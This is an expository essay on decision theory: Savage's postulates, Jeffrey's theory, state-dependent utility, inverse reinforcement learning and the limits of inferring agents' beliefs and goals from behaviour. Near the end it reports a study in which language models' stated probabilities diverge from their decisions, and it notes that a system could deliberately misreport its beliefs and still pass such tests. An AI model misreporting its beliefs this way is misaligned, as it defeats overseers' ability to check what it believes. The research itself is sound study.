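Anna isn't given the probability of rain the way she would be given the odds in a lottery. To handle such cases, Savage set out to derive probabilities and utilities together from preferences alone. *On rereading Savage* (2021) describes the result as a combination of von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility with the subjective probability of Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti. Savage thought that Ramsey's essays, though they had had little influence, were close in spirit to the first five chapters of his own book.

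In Savage's best-known example, your wife has broken five good eggs into a bowl for an omelet, and you have to decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten.

| | The sixth egg is good | The sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelet | no omelet, and five good eggs destroyed |
| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelet, and a saucer to wash | five-egg omelet, and a saucer to wash |
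| Throw it away | five-egg omelet, and one good egg destroyed | five-egg omelet |

As in Anna's umbrella table, the columns are states and the cells are outcomes, which Savage calls "consequences". An event is a set of states. Each row is an act, which is a function that assigns an outcome to each state. Two acts with the same outcome in every state therefore count as the same act.

The agent has a preference relation over acts, on which Savage places seven postulates. In plain words, they are:

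1. Her preferences are complete and transitive.
2. If two acts have the same outcomes outside some event, her preference between them doesn't depend on what those shared outcomes are.
3. If she prefers one outcome to another, she still prefers it given any event that she doesn't regard as virtually impossible.
4. If she would rather stake a prize on one event than on another, changing the prize doesn't change this.
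5. She prefers at least one outcome to another.
6. If she prefers one act to another, she can divide the world into events so small that altering either act's outcome on any one of them leaves her preference unchanged.
7. If every outcome of one act is at least as good as a second act taken as a whole, then the first act is at least as good as the second. The same holds with "at most as good" throughout. (This matters only for acts with infinitely many possible outcomes.)

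The second postulate is Savage's formal version of the sure-thing principle, which he introduced with a businessman who is thinking of buying a property before a presidential election. He would buy it if he knew the Republican would win, and he would also buy it if he knew the Democrat would win, so he should buy it without knowing. The postulate itself concerns pairs of acts like these:

| | Rain | No rain |
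|---|---|---|
| f | book | 10 euros |
| g | concert | 10 euros |
| f′ | book | nothing |
| g′ | concert | nothing |

If Anna prefers f to g, she must prefer f′ to g′. The acts in each pair differ only if it rains, and in that case both pairs offer the same choice between a book and a concert. An expected-utility maximiser always satisfies this principle, because the "no rain" column adds the same amount to the expected utility of both acts in a pair. Some people violate the principle in well-known experiments.

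Whether preferences satisfy the third postulate depends on how we describe the outcomes. Savage imagines a person who can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racket before a picnic. He prefers the bathing suit, but would prefer the racket if he learned that the picnic would be nowhere near water. These preferences would violate the postulate if owning the suit and owning the racket counted as outcomes. For Savage, the outcomes are such things as a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on a beach with a new racket while the friends swim, and the person's ranking of those shouldn't depend on where the picnic is.

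### How bets define "more probable than"

Savage finds out which of two events a person thinks more probable by seeing which he would rather bet on. Suppose a man is holding a brown egg and a white egg. We let him pick one and offer him a dollar if it turns out to be good, and we promise to replace both eggs with fresh ones whatever happens. If he picks the brown egg, he thinks it is more likely to be good than the white one. We replace the eggs so that he has no other interest in whether they are good. Ramsey chose a proposition that the person doesn't care about for a similar reason.

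More generally, suppose the agent prefers outcome x to outcome y. Event A is more probable than event B for her if she prefers "x if A, y otherwise" to "x if B, y otherwise". The fourth postulate ensures that this ranking of events doesn't depend on which such pair of outcomes is used. The fifth ensures that she prefers at least one outcome to another.

So far we have only an ordering of events. *Great Expectations. Part I* explains that the first five postulates don't yield a unique set of probabilities, but adding the sixth does. Savage justifies the sixth by imagining a coin that the agent can toss as often as she likes. Suppose Anna regards every sequence of ten tosses as equally likely, which gives 1,024 equally likely events. (Savage's proof needs only something close to equality.) She would rather bet on rain than on any 307 of the sequences, but would rather bet on any 308 than on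 rain. Her probability for rain must then lie between 307/1,024 and 308/1,024, or roughly 0.2998 and 0.3008. With twenty tosses there are more than a million sequences, so we can narrow the range to less than a millionth. Only one number stays within the range however many tosses we add, and that number is her probability for rain.

Savage then shows that the agent is indifferent between acts that give the same outcomes with the same probabilities, so she treats acts as lotteries. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence and continuity axioms follow from Savage's postulates, so he can use their proof to derive the agent's utilities.

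The theorem is that if an agent satisfies the seven postulates, her preferences match expected utility for exactly one probability function and for a utility function that is unique except for its zero point and unit. This uniqueness holds only among models in which an outcome has the same utility in every state. That restriction matters a lot to whether the probabilities are really her beliefs.

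The postulates also restrict what she can want, because they imply that her utilities have an upper and a lower limit. Savage didn't know this in 1954, when he discussed whether to add such a limit as a separate assumption. In the 1972 edition he reported that he and Peter Fishburn had since discovered that the postulates already required one. An agent who valued each extra life saved as much as the one before, however many there were, could not satisfy all seven postulates, though it is hard to see what would be inconsistent about valuing lives in that way.

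### Measuring Anna's belief in rain

In practice we can measure a probability much more quickly by borrowing a lottery. Offer Anna a choice between these two gambles:

- 100 euros if it rains tomorrow, and otherwise nothing;
- a lottery ticket with a stated chance of winning 100 euros, and otherwise nothing.

If the lottery's chance is 10%, she prefers to bet on rain. If it is 50%, she prefers the lottery. We keep adjusting the chance until she is indifferent, which happens at 30%. Let r be her probability for rain. Then

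r × U(100) + (1 − r) × U(0) = 0.3 × U(100) + 0.7 × U(0).

This simplifies to (r − 0.3) × (U(100) − U(0)) = 0. Since she would rather have 100 euros than nothing, r is 0.3. We don't need to know how much she values the money, because the prize is the same in both gambles.

In a survey of these theories, Fishburn calls the lottery's probabilities "extraneous scaling probabilities" because they come from outside the agent. Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann built a well-known theory on them in 1963. The shortcut requires Anna to believe the stated 30%, whereas Savage builds the scale from events whose probabilities she has judged herself. The shortcut also requires 100 euros to matter as much to her on a wet day as on a dry one.

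With the original utilities, the umbrella was worth carrying only if the probability of rain was above one half, so Anna should leave it at home. Savage wanted to use the theory in this way, to check his own decisions for consistency and to make complicated decisions depend on simpler ones. Anna's beliefs are derived from her preferences between simple bets and then used to settle a choice she was unsure of, so the reasoning isn't circular.

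### Acts nobody could choose

Savage insisted that we should determine people's preferences, at least in principle, from their decisions between acts and not from introspection, but his theorem uses preferences that no decision could reveal.

The omelet problem has two states and six outcomes. Since an act can assign any outcome to each state, there are 36 acts, and Savage's theory requires preferences over all of them. The cook can perform only three. The other 33 include the constant act that gives "five-egg omelet, and one good egg destroyed" in both states. That outcome is impossible if the sixth egg is rotten, because the other five are in the omelet and no good egg is left to destroy. Yet Savage's method needs constant acts. *Qualitative Decision Theory with Sugeno Integrals* (2013) explains that Savage uses them to recover the agent's ranking of outcomes, and uses two-outcome acts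 to recover her beliefs.

This problem gets worse as we describe outcomes in more detail, because the more detailed an outcome is, the less sense it makes to attach it to every state. "A refreshing swim with friends" can't be what happens at a picnic with no water nearby. Yet the picnic example required enough detail that an outcome's value wouldn't depend on the state. Savage saw part of the difficulty and admitted that an outcome free of all further uncertainty is an idealisation that we can perhaps never approximate well. For example, a man deciding whether to buy a convertible is choosing a further gamble on the weather, his health and his finances. Savage also found that a simplified description of a decision can satisfy all seven postulates and still yield the wrong probabilities.

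Even ordinary preferences can be hard to observe. Savage describes a hot man who prefers a swim to a shower and a shower to a glass of beer. Offered all three, he takes the swim. If we then ask him to choose between the shower and the beer, he is choosing what to have in addition to a swim, so his choice may not show which he prefers on its own. The statistician W. Allen Wallis suggested that the man rank all three, after which we draw two at random and give him whichever he ranked higher. His ranking is then a real choice because it affects what he gets. But this method works only for things an experimenter could provide, so it doesn't help with the impossible omelet.

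*A Savage-Like Axiomatization for Nonstandard Expected Utility* (2017) argues that requiring preferences over every conceivable act isn't restrictive, because we can add hypothetical acts without changing any of the agent's original preferences. This is true, but someone who wants to define beliefs by choices needs facts about what the agent would choose, and there may be no such facts for the added acts. We can't simply leave these acts out either. *Subjective Expected Utility and Psychological Gambles* (2023) points out that Savage's proof strategy works only if the theory includes every act with finitely many outcomes.

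Gaifman and Liu (2017), in *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory*, show that two constant acts are enough, provided the agent doesn't regard them as equally good and we assign utilities only to gambles with finitely many outcomes. This removes most of the strange constant acts, but the agent still has to compare a great many gambles that nobody will offer her.

Savage was content to ask people what they would do in an imagined situation. He thought this was a compromise if the theory is meant to predict behaviour, but exactly right if we use it to check our own decisions. That seems reasonable, but the answers are reports of hypothetical judgements, which are much richer but less behavioural evidence than the shopper's receipts.

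### Jeffrey and Bolker's single set of propositions

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey avoided impossible acts by dropping the division into acts, states and outcomes. In the theory he published in 1965, beliefs and desires are both about propositions. "It rains", "Anna takes the umbrella" and "Anna stays dry" each have a probability and a desirability. An agent prefers one proposition to another if she would rather the first were true. The mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the theory's representation theorem.

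The desirability of a proposition is an average over the different ways in which it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. If A and B can't both be true, then

Des(A or B) = (P(A) × Des(A) + P(B) × Des(B)) / (P(A) + P(B)).

Suppose Anna gives rain a probability of 0.3 and a desirability of 2, and snow a probability of 0.1 and a desirability of 8. She thinks they won't both happen. "It rains or it snows" then has a desirability of (0.6 + 0.8) / 0.4 = 3.5. This is much closer to the desirability of rain than to that of snow, because rain is three times as probable.

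We can also use such averages to infer beliefs from preferences. Suppose rain and hail are equally unwelcome to Anna, and snow is better than either. If she would rather hear "it hails or snows" than "it rains or snows", she must think hail is less probable than rain, because hail pulls the average down less. This method doesn't require offering her a prize or imagining snow with the properties of rain.

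However, this test works only because Anna finds rain and hail equally bad. Savage could compare the probabilities of any two events by staking the same prize on each, but Jeffrey's propositions already have their own desirabilities. To compare rain with snow, we need to know how far apart their desirabilities are, and Anna's preferences don't fully determine this. Bolker's theorem therefore lets us change her probabilities and desirabilities together without changing her preferences. A discussion of *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* mentions two ways to make the probabilities unique: assume that her desirabilities have no limit, or take her judgements about which events are more probable as extra data.

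While Anna is still deciding whether to take the umbrella, Jeffrey's theory also gives her a probability for taking it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, Isaac Levi argued that such probabilities make no sense, while James Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz replied that they do, and that deliberation often requires them.

The theory is even further from observable choice than Savage's in one respect. Anna can prefer sunshine to rain, but she can't choose the weather. She is comparing how welcome each piece of news would be, and we would usually have to ask her which she prefers.

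### Do beliefs come before preferences?

A representation theorem doesn't settle what its probabilities and utilities are. *On rereading Savage* says that a person who satisfies the axioms behaves as if she had a probability function and a utility function, though she needn't be aware of either. We could take this as a definition, so that believing rain 30% likely is just having preferences with the right pattern. Or we could take it as a method of measurement, so that preferences indicate a belief without constituting it, as a thermometer indicates a room's temperature without making the room warm.

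Savage tied beliefs to preferences because he thought a state of mind that showed itself only in talk would have no bearing on decisions. If it shows itself in other ways, we should be able to test for it through behaviour. This is a good reason to want a behavioural test, but the test could be evidence of a belief rather than what the belief consists in. Ramsey first treated numerical degrees of belief as psychological quantities, but in *Probability and Partial Belief* (1929) he took them to express a condition of consistency on the theory that we act to maximise expected utility.

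Joyce and Richard Bradley are among the philosophers who treat belief and desire as more basic than preference. They hold that Anna prefers to take the umbrella because she thinks rain is likely and wants to stay dry, and that her preference is a judgement she reaches partly from those attitudes. If her belief were only a pattern in her preferences, it couldn't also have produced them.

Savage's fifth postulate suggests another argument for their view. Suppose Anna doesn't care what happens to her. She is then indifferent between all bets, so by Savage's definitions she treats every event as virtually impossible, including the event that something happens. Savage noticed this and excluded the case as uninteresting. But a person who had stopped caring about everything could still look at a black sky and think that it would probably rain, so her belief doesn't seem to depend on wanting anything.

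The belief-first view also makes incomplete preferences easier to understand. Anna may never have compared a week in Lisbon with a new bicycle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many philosophers deny that rationality requires her to have a preference here. Following Jeffrey, most decision theorists require only that she could extend her existing preferences into a complete and coherent set. If preferences come from beliefs and desires, we would expect gaps wherever she hasn't yet thought about the question. A theorist who derives Anna's beliefs from a complete preference relation has to fill those gaps first.

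However, those who put beliefs first can't rely on Savage's theorem to supply them. They have to explain what a degree of belief is, and why it should obey the laws of probability, without defining it by preferences. In *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), Joyce starts from two rankings, one of what the agent prefers and one of what she finds more probable. The second ranking is a version of the extra data that makes Jeffrey's probabilities unique. This approach requires some evidence of her beliefs other than her bets, such as what she tells us.

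Both sides tend to assume that Anna already has a probability of 0.3, which her answers reveal. Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, doubts that we need this assumption. On his account, an expected-utility analysis is an argument that compares the agent's problem to that of a gambler in a game of pure chance. Anna may have had no precise view about rain until someone asked her to compare it with a lottery, and she may have settled on 30% because the comparison seemed apt. It probably is apt for tomorrow's weather, but Shafer would allow that some other argument might be more convincing when she is deciding whether to change careers.

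## Can different beliefs and desires produce the same choices?

Anna was indifferent between a bet on rain and a 30% lottery. This means she gives rain a probability of 0.3 only if money matters as much to her on a wet day as on a dry one. If she takes taxis when it rains, she may value the money more then, and 0.3 would be wrong. This is a problem of identification, the question of whether the available data uniquely determine a model's hidden quantities, which here are beliefs and utilities.

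### Money that is worth more in the rain

Consider two women who bet on the weather:

- Clara gives rain a probability of 1/2, and each euro is worth twice as much to her if it rains.
- Dora gives rain a probability of 2/3, and a euro is worth the same to her in any weather.

Suppose a bet pays a euros if it rains and b euros if it stays dry. Its expected utility for Clara is ½ × 2a + ½ × b, or a + b/2. For Dora it is ⅔ × a + ⅓ × b, or ⅔ × (a + b/2). Dora's figure is always two thirds of Clara's, so they rank every possible bet in the same order. Given a choice between 10 euros if it rains and 15 euros if it stays dry, both bet on rain.

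Clara's utility is state-dependent, meaning that the same outcome has a different utility in different states. Once we allow this, we can trade beliefs against utilities almost without limit. Start with any probabilities P(s) and utilities U(x, s) for outcome x in state s. Choose any positive number w(s) for each state, and define

P′(s) = P(s) × w(s) / W and U′(x, s) = U(x, s) / w(s),

where W = Σ P(s) × w(s), which makes the new probabilities add up to 1. When we multiply a new probability by a new utility, w(s) cancels out. The new expected utility of every act is therefore the old one divided by W, and no preference changes. To turn Clara into Dora, set w at 2 for rain and 1 for dry weather. Other values of w would give rain any probability we like, as long as it is above 0 and below 1. If Anna values money as Clara does, her indifference to the 30% lottery means that her probability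 for rain is 3/17, or about 0.18.

Savage's probabilities are unique only if we rule out utilities like Clara's, and his postulates don't settle whether we should. They concern only preferences, and Clara's are the same as Dora's, so his method would assign both women a probability of 2/3. Meacham and Weisberg (2011) point out in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* that the standard theorems can't correctly represent agents with state-dependent utilities, and that people are arguably such agents. Savage could treat "10 euros on a wet day" and "10 euros on a dry day" as different outcomes, but that would add to the impossible acts his theory already needs.

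Giving Clara and Dora more evidence may not make their choices differ. If both hear a forecast that is twice as likely on wet days as on dry ones, Clara's probability for rain rises to 2/3 and Dora's to 4/5, but they still rank every bet the same way. If instead a forecaster they both trust completely announces that the chance of rain is exactly one half, Clara will go on betting as before, while Dora will stop favouring rain. To use this test, we must already know something about their beliefs, namely that they trust the forecaster.

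The difference matters to anyone advising them. If it rains on half of all days like this one, Dora is overestimating the chance of rain and Clara isn't.

### Beliefs that don't obey the laws of probability

Clara and Dora both have degrees of belief that obey the laws of probability, and they maximise expected utility. Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, pointed out that preferences like theirs also fit degrees of belief that break those laws, unless we simply assume that the agent maximises expected utility.

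We can change Anna's beliefs without changing her choice if we also change her decision rule. In the original umbrella table, her probabilities were 0.6 for rain and 0.4 for no rain. Suppose her degrees of belief are instead the squares of these, 0.36 and 0.16, which add up to 0.52, and she weights each utility by the square root of her degree of belief. The weights are again 0.6 and 0.4, so taking the umbrella still scores 5 and leaving it still scores 4.

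This may not be a real difference. The squares put events in the same order of likelihood, so they may be another scale for the same beliefs, as Fahrenheit is for temperature. Clara and Dora differ more clearly, because Clara thinks rain and dry weather equally likely and Dora doesn't. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* discusses when two representations describe different psychologies and when they are only notational variants. It argues that until we can answer this question, it is unclear what we are claiming when we represent Anna's beliefs as probabilities.

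### What a representation theorem proves

Meacham and Weisberg argue that we can't use representation theorems to explain what degrees of belief and utilities are, or to justify the rules that beliefs should obey the laws of probability and that people should maximise expected utility. A theorem shows only that an agent's preferences match those of some possible expected-utility maximiser. They observe that we can represent a cash machine as a human bank teller who never tires, even though it isn't one.

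In their main example, Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him Moriarty's beliefs and desires but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants Irene Adler in danger and thinks a certain plan would put her there, yet he prefers a plan that keeps her safe. The theorem depends only on his preferences, so it still assigns him his old probabilities and utilities, which no longer match his beliefs and desires.

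Nobody could be in this state if beliefs and desires were necessarily connected to preferences. Meacham and Weisberg argue that the theorem doesn't supply this connection, so we have to add it as an assumption, and they think any such assumption leads to trouble. If it is an empirical claim about people, there is a good deal of evidence against it. People give in to temptation and act against what they know to be in their interest. Beliefs are also tied to emotions. Many people who know that cockroaches are harmless would rather leave the room than brush one off a desk. If the assumption isn't empirical, they argue, the resulting view is uninteresting. We can stipulate that "Holmes's beliefs" means whatever numbers the theorem produces, but then we are no longer talking about the beliefs we wanted to know about.

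The same gap affects the argument that people ought to have probabilistic beliefs. Showing that a rational person's preferences generate some probability function doesn't show that the function represents her beliefs. Easwaran (2014) also makes this point in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, and prefers to start from probabilities that we can justify by the aim of having beliefs close to the truth.

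These arguments affect anyone who wants to say that Anna took the umbrella because she thought rain was 60% likely, but not someone who uses the numbers only to summarise her preferences. Meacham and Weisberg would leave it to psychologists to find out whether people have anything like degrees of belief and, if so, how those behave.

### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

A long series of choices gives us much more data about a person than a few bets do. Economists call the study of such series "dynamic discrete choice". The parallel field in computer science is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies a reward, and a program learns by trial and error how to get as much of it as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward from the behaviour. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*,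 compare the two fields and find that they use nearly the same mathematics.

The model has three ingredients:

- a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s;
- beliefs p(s′ | s, a) about which state s′ will come next;
- a discount factor β between 0 and 1, which is how much a reward counts if it comes one step later.

We can calculate an agent's policy from its beliefs and desires. The value of an action, Q(s, a), is its immediate reward plus the value the agent expects to get from then on, multiplied by a discount factor β. A perfect maximiser would always take the action with the highest value, but people in what looks like the same situation often choose differently. Economists attribute this to factors that the person can see and the observer can't. Under a standard assumption about these factors, the probability of each action is proportional to the exponential of its value. If someone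 cycles to work three times as often as she takes the bus, cycling must be worth log 3, or about 1.1, more to her than the bus. This is only the difference between two values, each of which combines an immediate reward with everything she expects to follow.

We can't uniquely recover the three ingredients from the policy because there are too many unknowns. With two states and two actions, there are nine: one discount factor, four rewards and four independent transition probabilities. The policy gives us only two numbers, the probability of choosing the first action in each state.

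Even if we know the agent's beliefs and discount factor, many sets of rewards fit the same policy. Suppose a taxi driver starts each day either in the city centre or at the airport, and can work where he is or spend the day moving to the other place. A day's work is worth 5 to him in the centre and 4 at the airport, and a day spent moving is worth nothing. His discount factor is 0.9. He will stay in the centre if he starts there, and move there if he starts at the airport. The last column gives another set of rewards that leads to the same behaviour.

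| | True reward | Reshaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| In the centre: work there | 5 | 5 |
| In the centre: set off for the airport | 0 | 9 |
| At the airport: work there | 4 | 3 |
| At the airport: set off for the centre | 0 | −10 |

The reshaped rewards make him seem to love setting off for the airport and hate leaving it. But later losses always cancel the extra 9. If he returns the next day, he loses 10, which is 9 after a day's discounting. If he stays at the airport instead, he loses 1 every day, and those losses also total 9 after discounting.

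We can construct such rewards for any problem by assigning an arbitrary number h(s) to each state and setting

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + β × Σ p(s′ | s, a) × h(s′) − h(s),

where the sum runs over the possible next states. In the table, h is 10 for the airport and 0 for the centre. Andrew Ng and colleagues described this "reward shaping" in 1999 and showed that it leaves the best policy unchanged. Rawat and Rust mention an extreme case, in which we set the reward for each action equal to the logarithm of the probability that the agent takes it. This fits any record perfectly. An agent with those rewards would have nothing to gain by looking ahead, yet it would behave exactly like one that plans years in advance.

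Two models that fit the original data equally well can make different predictions when the environment changes. Suppose the police close the airport road and turn every taxi back, so that a driver who sets off for the airport is still in the centre the next morning. The real driver goes on working in the centre for 5 a day. The model with the reshaped rewards makes the absurd prediction that the driver will set off for the airport every day, collecting 9 each time without the later deduction that used to offset it. Rawat and Rust raise the same worry about self-driving cars, noting that a reward inferred from city traffic may fail on country roads if it partly reflects how city traffic moves.

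Economists deal with this by making assumptions. One is that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, which economists call "rational expectations". The beliefs can then be estimated from the data, but economists who assume this can't discover that people are mistaken. Another is that we know the reward for one action in every state. If we knew that moving was worth nothing to the taxi driver, wherever he started, we could rule out the reshaped column. In a study of people reading serialised fiction, the researchers assumed that giving up on a story was worth zero. Rawat and Rust warn that such assumptions are far from harmless, because a model with a wrong one can still fit the observed behaviour perfectly. They also cite results showing that some predictions are the same whichever of the fitting rewards we use.

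We could also watch the agent in more than one environment. If a driver works in the centre while the road is closed, we can rule out the reshaped rewards. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved in 2021 that two environments are enough to identify an agent's rewards up to a constant, provided that we know the agent's beliefs and discount factor and that actions have sufficiently different effects in the two environments.

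### Inferring beliefs from tennis serves

In some situations we have a good idea what people want, so we can use their choices to find out what they believe. Rawat and Rust give the example of a professional tennis player serving. The states are the possible scores within a game, and the actions are serving to the receiver's left, to the right or at the body. The reward is 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. With the reward fixed, and some restrictions on the form the beliefs can take, we can infer from the player's choices of direction how he thinks each serve affects his chances of winning.

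Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2025), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, applied this approach to records of professional matches. If the players were in the equilibrium that game theory predicts, every serving strategy would give the same chance of winning the game, but the data didn't fit this prediction. For most of the elite servers, the researchers calculated a strategy that would have won significantly more often. According to Rawat and Rust, Anderson and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the servers' distorted beliefs about what works.

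The conclusion depends on the assumed reward being correct. Professionals almost certainly want to win their service games, but a player might also want to save energy or keep his best serve for a later set. Even if he cares only about winning the game, he might have accurate beliefs but be bad at working out how to act on them.

### Agents who may be planning badly

Suppose a woman loses every game of chess she plays against her nephew. Here are three explanations of the same moves:

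- she wants to win and plays badly;
- she wants to lose and plays well;
- she plays those moves out of habit, whatever she wants.

The AI researchers Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that we can't uniquely split a policy into a reward and a way of planning. Unlike the problem in the taxi driver's case, this one remains even if we watch the agent in every environment. A woman who wants to lose a game and always picks the best move for losing will make the same moves as one who wants to win but always picks the worst move for winning, whatever the opponent or the position.

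Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation isn't enough to identify someone's desires from her choices. If we describe a chess player as wanting to win and choosing her moves in a certain way, we can reverse both the aim and the way of choosing. The new description predicts the same moves and is barely longer. We ordinarily assume that people who sit down to play chess want to win and have some idea how. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions "normative" and argue that we can't derive them from observation alone.

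Separating an agent's aims from its beliefs is similarly difficult. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, reports that without further assumptions we can't recover both an agent's goal and its model of the world from its behaviour, even in principle. The positive results that follow therefore all assume that we know what the agent is trying to achieve, or at least that it is good at achieving it.

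### What an agent's competence reveals

Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved one such result for agents that do well in many environments. To explain the idea, Levine uses the example of an agent that chooses between two treatments and cares only about curing the patient.

Suppose treatment A can cure only patients who have a certain hidden condition, and B can cure only those who don't. The agent expects A to cure a fraction a of the patients with the condition and B to cure a fraction b of those without it. We control how common the condition is and tell the agent that each patient has it with probability α. The agent's expected chance of success is α × a with A and (1 − α) × b with B. We then raise α gradually from 0. At first the agent chooses B. If it switches to A at α = 0.4, then 0.4 × a = 0.6 × b, so it behaves as if A were one and a half times as effective as B.

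To find the actual rates, we need another experiment, in which every patient has the condition and B cures them at a rate we choose and announce. If the agent switches from A to B when this rate passes 0.9, then a is 0.9, so b must be 0.6. We measured Anna's belief in rain this way, and the method has the same weakness here, because an agent that secretly minded the cost of treatment A would switch at a different rate.

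Richens and Everitt's theorem generalises this. An intervention is a change to one part of the environment, such as fixing the value of a variable or hiding information from the agent. The agent's regret is how far its results fall short of the best possible. If an agent has no regret under every intervention in a large family, we can use its choices to recover the exact causal structure and probabilities of everything that affects its utility, except in rare cases such as exact ties. If its regret is small, we can recover them approximately, and the error shrinks in proportion to the regret when the regret is small enough.

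Levine uses a thermostat to show why the interventions matter. In normal use, a thermostat appears to pursue a temperature, but if we connect it to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it will respond to a cold room by making the room colder. An agent that kept succeeding after such changes would have to respond differently to different causal arrangements, so we can infer the arrangements from its responses.

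The theorem covers only agents whose implied beliefs are nearly right. A doctor with badly mistaken beliefs about the treatments would have high regret, so the theorem guarantees nothing about her. It also assumes that a decision doesn't affect the other variables that determine the utility, and that we can question the agent as often as we like and learn its exact policy each time. Levine lists a version for a limited number of noisy observations as an open problem. The agent's choices imply the recovered model, but the theorem doesn't show that anything inside the agent represents it.

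*General agents contain world models* (2025), by Richens, Everitt and David Abel, extends the approach to agents that pursue goals over many steps. For example, suppose a robot must push a sticky door 100 times, and must bet beforehand on whether the door will open more than k times. A competent robot bets that it will when k is low and that it won't when k is high. If the robot switches at about k = 30, its choices imply that a push opens the door about 30% of the time. By the theorem, if an agent can handle a large enough family of such goals, its policy alone determines how likely each action is to lead to each next state. According to Levine, the bound on the error falls with the square root of the number of sub-goals in a chain, so making the chains four times as long halves the bound. This holds even for agents that usually fail to reach their goals.

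### When past behaviour doesn't settle the next choice

Usually we have watched an agent in only one setting, rather than under a large family of interventions, and want to know what it will do in another. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how much we can predict in that case. They assume that the agent maximises a utility we can observe and has correct beliefs about the effects of its decisions in the original setting.

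Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI system with two treatments, which we can call tablets and injections. Two in five patients have good blood pressure. We know that injections help all of these patients and tablets help half. We also know how the other patients respond while their blood pressure is poor. The hospital now wants to use the system on patients who take a second drug that gives everyone good blood pressure. The researchers construct two models that the system might have learned, both of which fit everything observed so far.

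| | Helped in the original setting | Helped with the second drug, model 1 | Helped with the second drug, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tablets | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| Injections | 60% | 80% | 40% |

In the original setting, the system prefers injections whichever model it has learned. With the second drug, it will choose injections if it has learned model 1 and tablets if it has learned model 2.

The patients who already had good blood pressure give injections a lead of 20 percentage points across the whole group. The other 60% of patients have never had good blood pressure, so the system might believe that every one of them would then respond only to injections, or only to tablets. The overall lead of injections could therefore be anything from −40 to +80 points, depending on the model. This range rules out some beliefs, but we still can't tell which treatment the system will choose.

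If four in five patients had started with good blood pressure and responded in the same way, the known lead would have been 40 points. The remaining fifth could have changed it by only 20 either way, so we could have predicted injections with certainty. Bellot and colleagues prove an exact condition for when we can rule out at least one decision in a new setting. Broadly, we are more likely to be able to if the circumstances of the new setting were already common in the old one. They also show that we can't infer from behaviour alone whether an AI system regards its own decisions as fair or harmful.

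### Comparing stated beliefs with actions

We could ask Clara how likely she thinks rain is. If she says 50%, we can infer from her bets that money is worth more to her in the rain. But this helps only if the probability she reports is the one she acts on.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, compared the probabilities that large language models state with the decisions they make. They used four medical tasks: diagnosing structural heart disease, diagnosing diabetes, and assessing young children with a fever or persistent crying. For each task they sampled 200 cases and ran each one five times. They gave a model the facts of a case and asked for the probability that the patient had the condition. In a separate conversation, so that the first answer couldn't influence the second, they gave it the same facts and asked it to diagnose the condition,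 rule it out or defer. They tested GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama-4 Scout, all from 2025.

They looked for two things that should hold for any roughly rational agent that acts on its stated probabilities. They didn't assume that they knew what the models valued, or that the models always chose the best action.

The stated probability should include everything the agent knows about the diagnosis. Suppose a model states a 30% probability for two groups of patients but diagnoses the condition in only one group, and those patients turn out to be ill more often. The model must have used information that it left out of its stated probability. Yamin and colleagues found this discrepancy in all 16 combinations of task and model. To measure its size, they predicted the true diagnoses from the stated probabilities alone, then from the probabilities and the models'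 actions together, and compared the errors.

| Model | Average fall in prediction error |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% |
| Llama-4 Scout | 15.2% |

For DeepSeek R1 and for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the margin of error on these averages includes zero. The discrepancies were largest for heart disease, where the error fell by 16.3% on average.

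The other requirement is that, as the stated probability rises, the model's choices shift towards actions that make more sense if the patient is ill. The requirement clearly held in nine of the 16 combinations. In six more, the data were compatible with it but didn't show a definite shift at every step. Llama-4 Scout violated it on the fever cases.

The stronger models' stated probabilities were a fairly good but incomplete guide to what those models did. However, when the researchers asked for a patient's overall risk and for the risk given each possible value of some further fact, the answers were often inconsistent with each other. This could happen even when a model did well on the tests of action.

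Yamin and colleagues say that passing their tests is closer to failing to disprove a reported belief than to proving that the model holds it, since a sophisticated enough system could deliberately misreport its beliefs and still pass. A model would also pass if it reported Dora's 2/3 whenever it acted on Clara's 1/2 and overstated every other probability in the same consistent way. Its reports would still contain all its information about the patient, and its actions would still shift in the right direction as the reported numbers rose.

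## When is a pattern of choices inconsistent?

Clara's bets fitted too many combinations of beliefs and desires, whereas no fixed ranking of baskets fitted both of the fruit shopper's purchases, (2, 4) and then (4, 2). Sen (1993), who had himself proposed several of the standard consistency conditions, argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that we can't tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms.

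### The last apple

In Sen's main example, a fruit basket reaches a dinner guest with one apple left in it. She would like the apple, but it would be rude to take the last one, so she takes nothing. If there had been two apples, she would have taken one. Her choices are:

- from nothing and the first apple, she picks nothing;
- from nothing, the first apple and a second apple, she picks the first apple.

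Her choices break contraction consistency, which requires her to pick the first apple from the smaller menu too. They also break the weak and strong axioms of revealed preference, as Bossert and Suzumura point out in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (2008). But her behaviour isn't odd once we know about her manners.

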